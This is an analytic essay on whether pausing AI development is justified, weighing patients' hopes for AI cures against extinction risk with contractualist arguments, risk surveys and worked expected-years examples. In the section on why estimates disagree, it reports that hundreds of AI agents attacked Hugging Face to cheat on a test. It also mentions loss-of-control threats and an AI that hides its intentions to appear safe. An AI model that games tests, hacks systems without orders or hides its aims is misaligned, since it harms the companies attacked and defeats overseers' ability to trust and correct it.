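Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He expects Bostrom to answer any attack on the conclusions by saying that he was only working out what follows from that starting point. Häggström finds this evasive, because Bostrom chose which analysis to publish now and which to leave for a future that may never come. This may be a fair criticism of Bostrom's priorities, but it does little to strengthen the healthy man's complaint, because he already exists and Bostrom counts him.

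Häggström's point about preferences matters more here. He cares about future generations as well as the length and quality of his own life, and thinks most people's preferences differ greatly from the ones in Bostrom's models. He suggests that the average person wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. Overruling people because they are confused about what they want would be paternalism, and Häggström rejects paternalism that carries a 95% chance of killing everyone.

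If Häggström is right about what people want, Bostrom's 1,400 years can't count in full on the woman's side, because a person who doesn't much want to live for centuries loses less by missing the chance. But he is guessing, and he seems to have a healthy person in mind. Someone with two years to live might take the question more seriously. He also overstates his case in calling Bostrom's position accelerationist, since in many of Bostrom's calculations the best choice is to wait for years. His objection that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent" is stronger. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

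### Who holds the gun

Russell made the roulette comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting private companies play the game "with every human being on earth" is "a total dereliction of duty" by governments.

Russian roulette with one round in a six-chamber revolver carries a 17% chance of death. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy 2023), an essay by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, compares building superintelligence to playing with "a live round in almost every chamber", which would be an 83% chance with five rounds in six. Yampolskiy now puts the chance of extinction above 99%. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that this figure reflects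 his belief that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, rather than a measured probability. He compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because the controls would have to work forever without a single mistake.

Bostrom's reply that people will also die without superintelligence is the hardest for opponents of AI risk to answer. The woman would still be at risk of dying if AI were banned.

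But Bostrom's answer is only about the odds. In Russell's analogy, the players also point the gun at other people and keep the winnings. Death from heart disease involves neither. Someone who accepts everything Bostrom says about mortality could still object to a company imposing the risk.

### The case for a ban

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between gambling on AI now and never having its benefits a false dichotomy, and recommend "taking the time to do the job properly". In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, they write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". Almost everyone alive today will be dead by then. For the woman, and very probably for the man, a delay that long is the same as never having the benefits.

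Yampolskiy's proposal gives her more. In 2023 he and Hunt asked for a pause, but he now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, alongside narrow systems that each do one job. His example is a model that only folds proteins, which researchers would use to cure diseases. If such tools are good enough, the woman gets her drug under the ban, and the only people with a serious complaint are those whose cure needed something more general. But Bostrom doubts that AI weaker than AGI would lower death rates quickly.

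Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to be an international treaty because a national law couldn't protect even the country that passed it. As their campaign page *March to Stop Superintelligence* explains, companies elsewhere would carry on, and a superintelligence would kill people in every country, wherever it was built. The treaty would need monitoring and enforcement, as treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do. If a country went ahead anyway, the others might have to use military force, and Yudkowsky and Soares think preventing human extinction would justify even a war. They point out that the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons.

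Their case doesn't depend on anyone's Faust parameter. They say that critics who expect countries to break the treaty are imagining a technology with a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some government might take that bet, but they think building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would be "global suicide". If they are right, the woman has almost no complaint against a ban, because the AI that was supposed to cure her would have killed her first, and there is little need to weigh her death against the man's. But this conclusion depends on a forecast that catastrophe is nearly certain, so we can't use it to decide what to do if the risk is 5% or 20%.

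### Gambling for a larger total

The AI Frontiers guest essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) describes people who might run the risk for the sake of AI itself. Utilitarians count the wellbeing of every conscious being. If AIs were conscious and could be much happier and far more numerous than people, giving them nearly everything might produce the most total wellbeing. The essay imagines that voters decide to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians at an AI company, who believe AIs would run things better, release them anyway and accept some chance of human extinction.

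The evidence that anyone would do this is thin. The essay relies on the friendships, marriages and charitable connections of people at AI companies, though it says perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. It also cites one researcher's estimate, by Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. A contractualist can still reject the reasoning without knowing how many people follow it, because the man can't be asked to give up forty years on the grounds that total happiness would be greater without him.

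Häggström faults Bostrom for leaving out future generations. *Suicidal Compassion* criticises an earlier paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman for imagining a future in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. That second criticism doesn't apply to the argument for surgery, which counts only people who are alive now.

### Four complaints

These writers often treat several different objections as one. A person might complain about being killed, being endangered, being endangered for someone else's profit, or having no say. These complaints differ in strength, and some hold even if AI never harms anyone.

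| Complaint | Can a contractualist count it as a personal reason? | Does it remain if there is no catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Being killed | Yes | No |
| Being endangered | Yes, if the person's own prospects got worse | Yes on the ex ante measure, no on the ex post measure |
| Being endangered for others' profit | Only if unfair treatment counts as well as lost wellbeing | Yes, if it counts at all |
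| Having no say | Only if unfair treatment counts as well as lost wellbeing | Yes, if it counts at all |

The simplest complaint against AI risk is about being killed. A person killed by AI loses the years he would have had, and he suffers this loss only if AI actually kills him. This complaint is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is why their argument depends so heavily on their forecast.

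Being endangered is different from being harmed, because most people who are put at risk come to no harm. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed. Did Altman wrong anybody by taking the chance? Häggström's example of the first atomic bomb test raises the same question more clearly. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Colleagues who investigated thought this very unlikely, but the report on the question ended by calling for further work. Häggström dates the report to 1946, the year after the test, so nobody could have read that version beforehand. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

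The test endangered nobody in this way if danger depends on the true physical odds, but it endangered everyone on Earth, almost none of whom had heard of the bomb, if danger depends on what the people in charge knew. The ex ante measure fits the view based on what they knew better, since people have to justify a decision with the evidence they have when they make it, and good luck afterwards doesn't cancel the complaint. On the ex post measure, someone who never knew about the risk and lived to ninety has no complaint, although someone who spent years in fear of AI has suffered a real loss.

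Even ex ante, being exposed to a risk isn't enough to give someone a complaint. The passenger with the heart attack runs the same 1% risk as her family, but the jump improves her chances overall. AI likewise improved the woman's prospects overall at a 20% chance of catastrophe. The fact that everyone dies anyway can turn a risk into a benefit for a particular person, but only if that person expects to gain enough from AI to make up for the risk.

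The man would lose just as much if the AI that killed him had been built by a charity rather than for profit. It is also unclear whether money is the main motive. Häggström lists market incentives alongside the belief that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, each company's conviction that it should get there first, and overconfidence about safety. He suspects that Amodei cares more about glory than money. Russell thinks the heads of the main companies would like to stop but can't do so alone, because their investors would remove them.

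Profit matters more when we assess the complaints against a pause. If only investors lost from a pause, proceeding would be indefensible, because no loss of income is as bad as death. The companies need the woman's complaint to justify the risk, and they can appeal to it only to the extent that their work would bring her cure forward. If the treatment would reach only the rich, a poor man would bear the danger without sharing in the benefit. On Scanlon's broader view of complaints, he might also object that being used in this way is unfair, even if he survived.

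Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the angriest version of the complaint about having no say. It calls building superintelligence without the public's permission "a form of tyranny", and compares it to a fertilizer company announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely step in. But the company's conduct is wrong mainly because the compound is dangerous, since few people would demand a vote on a harmless one.

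Part of the complaint would remain even if AI posed no danger. Häggström points out that even successful AI would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks imposing that without democratic consent would be an injustice to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, don't treat a lack of consent as decisive. In *Are you anti-technology?*, also on the book's website, they say that informed volunteers may risk their own lives on mad inventions, but they also approve of London's burning coal to industrialize, although the smoke gave bystanders lung cancer. They justify this by the rise in living standards across society, but a strict contractualist couldn't offer that justification to a Londoner dying of cancer.

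People could also complain that they had no say in a pause. When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. He then asked what right anyone had to take AI away now that the world had seen what it could do. The woman could ask Yudkowsky and Soares the same question, and so could the citizens of a country that refused to sign their treaty but had to live under the ban anyway.

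## How likely the catastrophe and the cures are

The man's complaint depends on how likely a catastrophe is if AI development proceeds and how much of that risk a pause would remove. The woman's depends on how likely AI is to produce life-saving medicine and how soon that medicine would reach her. Bostrom mostly assumed values for these four quantities. Some evidence exists for each, but it consists largely of people's guesses.

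### What AI researchers expect

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About a tenth replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered before that summer's incidents.

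In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer to the same question was 5%. The median doubled in little more than a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, every version of the question had a median of either 5% or 10% in 2023.

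These answers also cover outcomes in which the man does not die. Some researchers would say people had been permanently disempowered if AI systems made every important decision, even if people went on living long and comfortable lives. That outcome would have no catastrophe victims.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and of forecasters with unusually good records how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered in May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

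| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than killing nearly everyone, so these experts should think an AI catastrophe is less likely than the table suggests. It is unclear how likely they think the rapid world is. In an earlier survey, they predicted that 23% of the panel would later say the world had turned out that way, which is different from giving it a 23% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers pointed out the problem, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

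People who have worked at the leading AI companies often give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according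 to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These are not necessarily the typical views of company staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed the interviews with Nanda and Irving, found people through its own contacts and admits that its sample is unrepresentative. The AI Impacts survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because it drew its sample from published papers and those companies now publish less.

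There are also people close to the industry who think the whole worry is misplaced. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI council on frontier risks, told CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the arguments "just don't really hold water" and appeal to a childish style of thinking. Many other researchers expect the worst harm to come from people who use AI against each other. Even so, when the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, only 7.8% found it not at all plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible. (A "major risk" could be a good deal less than extinction.)

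### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of this gap to the audience having chosen to attend. Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can do.

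Researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, they thought machines would probably do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that automating every *occupation* would probably not be possible until 2098. These questions are nearly equivalent, so the dates should be close together. Since they are 56 years apart, the same researchers' answers about extinction are unlikely to be precise.

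There is also no record of past deaths from superintelligence on which to base an estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. New evidence may not resolve that disagreement quickly, because experts interpret it differently. For example, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and to cheat on it, according to outside investigators cited by SMARTmania. A worried person would see this as AI breaking out of its enclosure and hacking a company without orders, while a sceptic would see it as AI trying to pass a test.

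Asking AI doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers clustered around 10%, but the models learned from text in which people argue about this very number.

A complaint against proceeding should be based on the risk *if nobody deliberately slows AI down*, but researchers in the big surveys weren't asked to estimate that. Someone who says 10% may be assuming that governments will step in once the danger is obvious. Some of the panel's forecasters expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. Their estimates would presumably be higher without that assumption. Williams's 70% does assume no deliberate slowdown, but it is one man's estimate.

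A reasonable range for the chance that AI kills nearly everyone this century, if development proceeds, is about 1% to 25%. This range is a judgement. The bottom is lower than the panel's 2% for slow progress because that figure includes catastrophes that most people survive. The top is the lowest estimate among the most worried quarter of the AI Impacts respondents. Yudkowsky and Soares would call the range far too low, and Guerrero-Saade would presumably call it too high.

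### What a pause might buy

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, more than 1,250 AI researchers and executives argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They concede that the tools for this don't exist yet, as Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports.

Both the optimists and the pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The median forecast of the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. A two-year pause would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because it would keep the world in the table's slow-progress scenario for only two years before progress resumed.

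No one has measured how much a year of extra time reduces the risk, but Bostrom's illustrative rates give a sense of scale. If the risk falls by 10% a year while researchers work on today's weaker systems, a two-year pause starting now would remove 19% of it, lowering a 10% risk to about 8%. If developers wait until AGI exists and then pause for 16 months, the risk would roughly halve at his faster rates, from 10% to 5%. The man would gain more from the later, shorter pause if he survived until then and the developers actually stopped.

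That proviso assumes a lot, and most of the ways Bostrom lists that a pause could backfire concern it. If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If one country stops, the work may move to states that cooperate less, or into secret programmes. If the law exempts national security, AI development may shift to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety work. A pause also prolongs the danger from existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to defend against.

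Some of these problems depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause. But Bostrom puts such leads at a few months at most, so the pause can't last long. He also sees some hope in a deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

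### Pauses that don't end

A pause that never ends is the worst case for the woman. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off at the edge. Governments could postpone the launch every time the date arrived, even if nobody was being irrational. If the people deciding how long she waits are neither very old nor very sick, waiting a few decades suits them personally, and by the time it no longer does, younger people may have replaced them.

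In 2023 Matthew Barnett, whose case for speed came up earlier, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He cited precedents on both sides. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a lasting treaty. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether. Barnett expects an AI moratorium to last too, because he can't see how anyone would prove that a system is safe. A system that hides its intentions would also look safe, so a pause that ends only with proof might last for decades.

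Barnett also argues that a pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years, and by one estimate for image recognition, better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months. If both trends continued through a pause, the cost of the same training run would fall by a factor of more than three every year, and by a factor of about 100,000 over ten years. At first inspectors would have to watch a few companies, but eventually they would have to watch almost anyone with a good computer. Barnett thinks only something like a global police state could do that. If the pause then ended, developers could use all the cheaper computing power and better algorithms at once, which might be more dangerous than never having paused.

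This calculation probably overstates the problem, since a serious ban would also slow work on chips and algorithms. Some of Barnett's critics reply that countries would abandon a pause before accepting a police state, so the risk of a police state is small. They add that the main benefits of pushing for a pause come from shorter pauses. Another reply is that a pause needn't stop safety research. Governments stopped testing nuclear bombs in the open air but still let scientists study nuclear physics. They could likewise exempt particular kinds of AI from a moratorium as experts came to understand them.

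These replies are convincing against the police state, but less so against a long pause. Much depends on what would end the pause. According to Common Dreams, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Congress could meet that condition within a couple of years. But the bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, so if the woman's cure required superintelligence, she would never get it.

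A one- or two-year pause that began now would probably remove between 0% and 20% of the risk, and one that developers saved for the arrival of AGI might remove up to half. These estimates are also judgements, and a badly designed pause could increase the risk.

### How much medicine to expect

In the best-known optimistic forecast, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would achieve in five to ten years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. On that view, a two-year pause could postpone a decade or more of ordinary medical progress.

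The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has the most useful numbers for comparison. In June and July 2026, the institute asked its panel about health under slow and rapid AI progress. These are the median expert's answers.

| | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
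| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Faster AI progress would prevent over a million deaths a year from these three diseases alone. But the experts expect far less than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's main model. Even if AI surpasses the best people by 2030, the median expert expects Americans to gain ten years of life by 2100 compared with the slow world. That is closer to Bostrom's modest case, in which success adds 20 years of life and the highest risk worth taking is 33%, compared with 97% in the main model.

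Perhaps the experts aren't taking their own scenario seriously enough. An AI that outdoes every biologist in 2030 would have 70 years to work on ageing, and it would be odd if it achieved only about as much as medicine has since 1950. But their doubts are specific. Doctors can already treat tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, and many experts blame the deaths on poverty and weak health systems, so they don't expect AI-discovered treatments to do much about these diseases in the near term. Several thought AI could still save these patients by making their countries richer.

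Surveys of people's hopes are weaker evidence. OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% thought AI would bring it sooner. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* points out, the survey measures expectations and doesn't show that AI has sped anything up.

### From a molecule to a patient

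Actual drugs give a better idea of the timing. Rentosertib is a possible treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills people within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, which it announced in 2021. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and possible benefit, in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was too short to show whether anyone lived longer.

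AI helped to find the molecule quickly, but four more years passed before even a small trial was reported. Regulators normally want much larger trials, and after those, companies still have to manufacture the drug and health services have to pay for it.

Finding a new use for an old drug can be much faster. Early in 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search existing medicines for possible COVID-19 treatments, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. American regulators allowed its emergency use that November, and trials found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients. Doctors already knew the drug was reasonably safe, and factories were already making it.

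Amodei thinks AI would speed up the later stages as well. In his view, trials take so long partly because most new drugs have small effects, which take many patients to detect. A drug with a large effect would need a smaller trial. That seems right for some diseases, but a trial of an anti-ageing treatment would still have to wait for people to age, unless researchers found an early sign of success that regulators trusted.

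This lag between discovery and treatment affects who the delay victims are. A pause beginning in 2027 would have little effect on drugs already in trials, so few patients dying in 2027 would lose a cure because of it. If a new molecule takes ten years to reach patients, most of the victims would die in the late 2030s. The woman may well be healthy today. She would still have a complaint, but nobody could identify her when governments decide on the pause, and she couldn't yet know that she would need the cure.

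### Does medicine need general AI?

Yampolskiy would ban general superintelligence and keep narrow tools for medicine. Such tools include the software that suggested baricitinib and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A pause on the most advanced general systems could exempt all of these, and it needn't withdraw models already on sale. OpenAI describes a seemingly terminal patient who used ChatGPT to find experimental treatments for a rare cancer, and families who used it to find possible treatments for rare diseases. These are the company's own success stories, but if they are accurate, the help came from models that a pause on new ones would leave in place.

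Amodei's forecast, however, depends on general systems. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments and invents new methods, and he says he doesn't mean a tool for analysing data. No one has neatly divided the expected benefits between the two kinds of AI, but the panel's answers allow a rough guess. The median expert expects American life expectancy to rise by 16 years in the rapid world and by six in the slow world, where AI is only an assistant. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fall in the slow world by a little over 40% as much as in the rapid world. So about 40% of the improvement might still happen even if AI development stopped permanently at the level of a capable assistant. That share includes medical progress unrelated to AI, and the rest would include gains from wealth as well as from new drugs.

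Some of the remaining 60% may be obtainable during a pause. Bostrom mentions specialised uses of AGI that don't require deploying it fully. If developers had an AGI and were holding it back for safety work, they could let it study cancer under close supervision. This would be possible only if the pause applied to deploying such systems and not to building them.

AI restricted to medicine could still do harm, though. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. According to CityNews, the company acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous virus. An exemption for biology would therefore allow some of the work that people who fear engineered pandemics most want to stop.

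### Plausible ranges

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, and no survey or model produced them directly.

| Quantity | Plausible range | What it mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills nearly everyone this century if development proceeds | 1% to 25% | Surveys of researchers and forecasters |
| Share of that risk removed by a pause of one or two years | None to 20% if it starts now, up to 50% if it starts when AGI arrives | Bostrom's illustrative rates, less an allowance for failure |
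| Chance that AI brings forward drugs that save many lives within 20 years | 80% to 95% | Early drug trials and the new use for baricitinib |
| Chance that AI largely stops ageing in time for most people alive today | 1% to 30% | Amodei's forecast against the panel's much lower one |
| Time from discovery to patients | One to three years for a new use of an old drug, eight to fifteen for a new molecule, longer in poor countries | The usual pace of trials, approval and distribution |

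Picking a number from each row independently would be a mistake, because an AI capable of stopping ageing would probably also be capable of killing everyone. An AI too weak to do either would give the man little to fear, but it would also give the woman less to hope for. The panel's forecasts fit this pattern, with both longer lives and five times the risk in the rapid world. Someone who dismisses the danger because they think AI will never be that powerful can't also claim centuries of extra life on the woman's behalf.

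## Complaints measured by each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by how it changes each person's prospects, so they can compare the complaints about AI before anyone knows whether a catastrophe or a cure is coming. One reason for measuring complaints this way is that almost every useful activity eventually kills somebody. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, mentions bridge building and aviation. If a contractualist didn't discount a death in a plane crash for how unlikely it was, no passenger's wish to travel faster could outweigh that death, and airlines would have to close.

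In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge policies by actual outcomes, they have trouble justifying the risks in most public policy. If they judge only by expected outcomes, they may end up doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets many small gains outweigh one person's ruin. James thinks contractualists can judge by expected outcomes and still rule out the worst trade-offs of this kind. He also thinks they must deny that luck affects whether an act was right.

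### Mass vaccination

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante measure with a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine fails. The children's risks are independent, so it is practically certain that some will die, about 1,000 in all.

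As Rüger explains the argument, it starts with a single child. Call her Ann, and suppose that life with a paralysed leg would be four-fifths as good for her as life in full health. If full health is worth 10 and death is worth 0, her expected wellbeing is

Vaccine 1: 8

Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 = 9.99

Vaccine 2 gives Ann better prospects, so anyone who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true for each of the other children. If Ann is among the 1,000 who die, the people who chose Vaccine 2 can still tell her parents that it was the best choice for her when they had to decide. They couldn't say that if they had chosen Vaccine 1. Rüger calls this argument "very seductive", but he rejects it.

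Frick also compares the million children with Clara, a child who faces the same choice alone. If Clara picks Vaccine 2 and it fails, she has no reason to complain about the choice. On the ex post measure, an unlucky child in the large group does have a complaint, because somebody was bound to die. According to Suikkanen, Frick finds this asymmetry odd. The unlucky child's complaint seems to get stronger because another child would have died in her place if she had survived, and Frick regards that as adding up complaints across possible worlds.

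The choice about AI differs from Mass Vaccination because people's interests conflict from the start. An early launch may improve a patient's prospects and worsen a healthy man's. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that such cases can't be broken down into identical gambles for each individual, so Frick's argument about Ann can't settle whether to pause AI. If AI kills the patient, the people who launched it may still be able to say that they improved her chances, but they can't say they improved the man's. Contractualists therefore have to compare his loss with hers.

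### The decomposition test

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante measure because it seems to permit terrible rules. For example, a rule might let scientists pick a few people at random and perform painful, dangerous experiments on them without their consent. This rule might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, since each person will probably benefit from the resulting medicine and never be picked.

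Suikkanen reports that Frick replies with a decomposition test. If a policy involves several voluntary acts over time, each act must be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. The rule about experiments fails this test at the last stage, because by then the scientists know whom they are about to hurt, and that person's prospects are no longer good. Vaccine 2 passes, because after the injection nobody has to do anything more to the children for whom it fails. James doubts that the problem with forced experiments is about probability. He thinks the issue is how much weight to give a person's interest in controlling her own body.

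Developing AI also involves several acts: training a model, testing it, releasing it and keeping it running. Under the decomposition test, good odds at the start of training don't excuse a release after the tests have gone badly. A policy can also pass at every stage and still be wrong, since each of Häggström's 35 releases might look acceptable on its own. A pause has stages too, because a government has to keep enforcing it while people fall ill.

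### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if companies launch it now, and a 5% chance if they launch it after a five-year pause. The pause then halves the risk, which is slightly more than the 41% reduction that five years of safety work would achieve at Bostrom's illustrative rate of 10% a year. Any catastrophe happens on the day of the launch. If there isn't one, cures arrive five years after the launch and add 20 years to the life of everyone still alive. Suppose we also know how long each person would live without AI.

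A young man with 55 years left can expect

Launch now: 0.90 × (55 + 20) = 67.5 years

Pause first: (0.05 × 5) + 0.95 × (55 + 20) = 71.5 years

The first term in the second line is the 5% chance that he lives through the pause and dies at the launch. A patient with eight years left would live to get the cures if AI launched now, but would die two years too early if it launched after the pause:

Launch now: 0.90 × (8 + 20) = 25.2 years

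Pause first: (0.05 × 5) + (0.95 × 8) = 7.85 years

| Years left without AI | Expected years if AI launches now | Expected years if it launches after a pause | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 67.5 | 71.5 | Gains 4.0 |
| 8 | 25.2 | 7.85 | Loses 17.35 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Gains 0.1 |

On these figures, the patient's complaint against the pause is more than four times as strong as the young man's complaint against launching. Even a newborn with 80 years left would gain only 5.25 years from the pause.

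The people with a serious complaint against the pause have between five and ten years left to live, so the sickest are not among them. Someone with one year left will die before the cures arrive in either case, and an immediate launch only puts that year at risk. The effect of the pause changes abruptly at five years, from a gain of half a year for someone with slightly less time left to a loss of 17.5 years for someone with slightly more.

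Everybody outside that range, and that would be most of the world, is better off with the pause. A strict contractualist must still choose to launch, because the number of people on each side makes no difference in a pairwise comparison.

### Changing the assumptions

The cures may never come. Let q be the chance that AI produces them, provided that it doesn't kill everyone. The young man then gains 3 + q years from the pause, and the patient loses 18q − 0.65 years. Their complaints are equal when

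3 + q = 18q − 0.65

which gives a q of about 21%. If the cures are less likely than that, the young man has the stronger complaint. Most of what he could lose in a catastrophe is the 55 years he would have had anyway, whereas the patient has little to gain from an early launch except the cure.

For the patient, q is the chance of a cure for her own disease that would give her 20 more years. It could easily be above 21% for some diseases, or below 21% if she is dying of old age.

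The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. In the first four rows of this table the pause halves the risk, and in the last row it cuts the risk by much more than half. The gains and losses are calculated assuming that the cures are certain to come if there is no catastrophe.

| Risk now | Risk after the pause | Young man gains | Patient loses | Value of q that makes their complaints equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
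| 1% | 0.5% | 0.4 years | 19.7 years | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.0 years | 17.35 years | 21% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0 years | 13.4 years | 73% |
| 30% | 15% | 12.0 years | 12.05 years | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 5% | 19.0 years | 11.75 years | None |

If the present risk is 30% and the pause lowers it to 5%, the young man has the stronger complaint however likely the cures are. If the pause only halves a 30% risk, the two complaints are almost equal when the cures are certain, and the young man's is stronger when there is any real doubt about the cures. If the risk is 1%, the patient has the stronger complaint even when the chance of a cure is small.

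Much longer lives would change the answer again. Suppose the cures add 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's main model, and the risk falls from 30% to 5%. The young man gains 364 expected years from the pause, but the patient loses 978. He will probably get the treatment under either policy, but she will get it only without a pause. Even a 3% chance of the cures would make her complaint the stronger one. That conclusion relies on counting the thousandth extra year as fully as the first, which many people wouldn't do.

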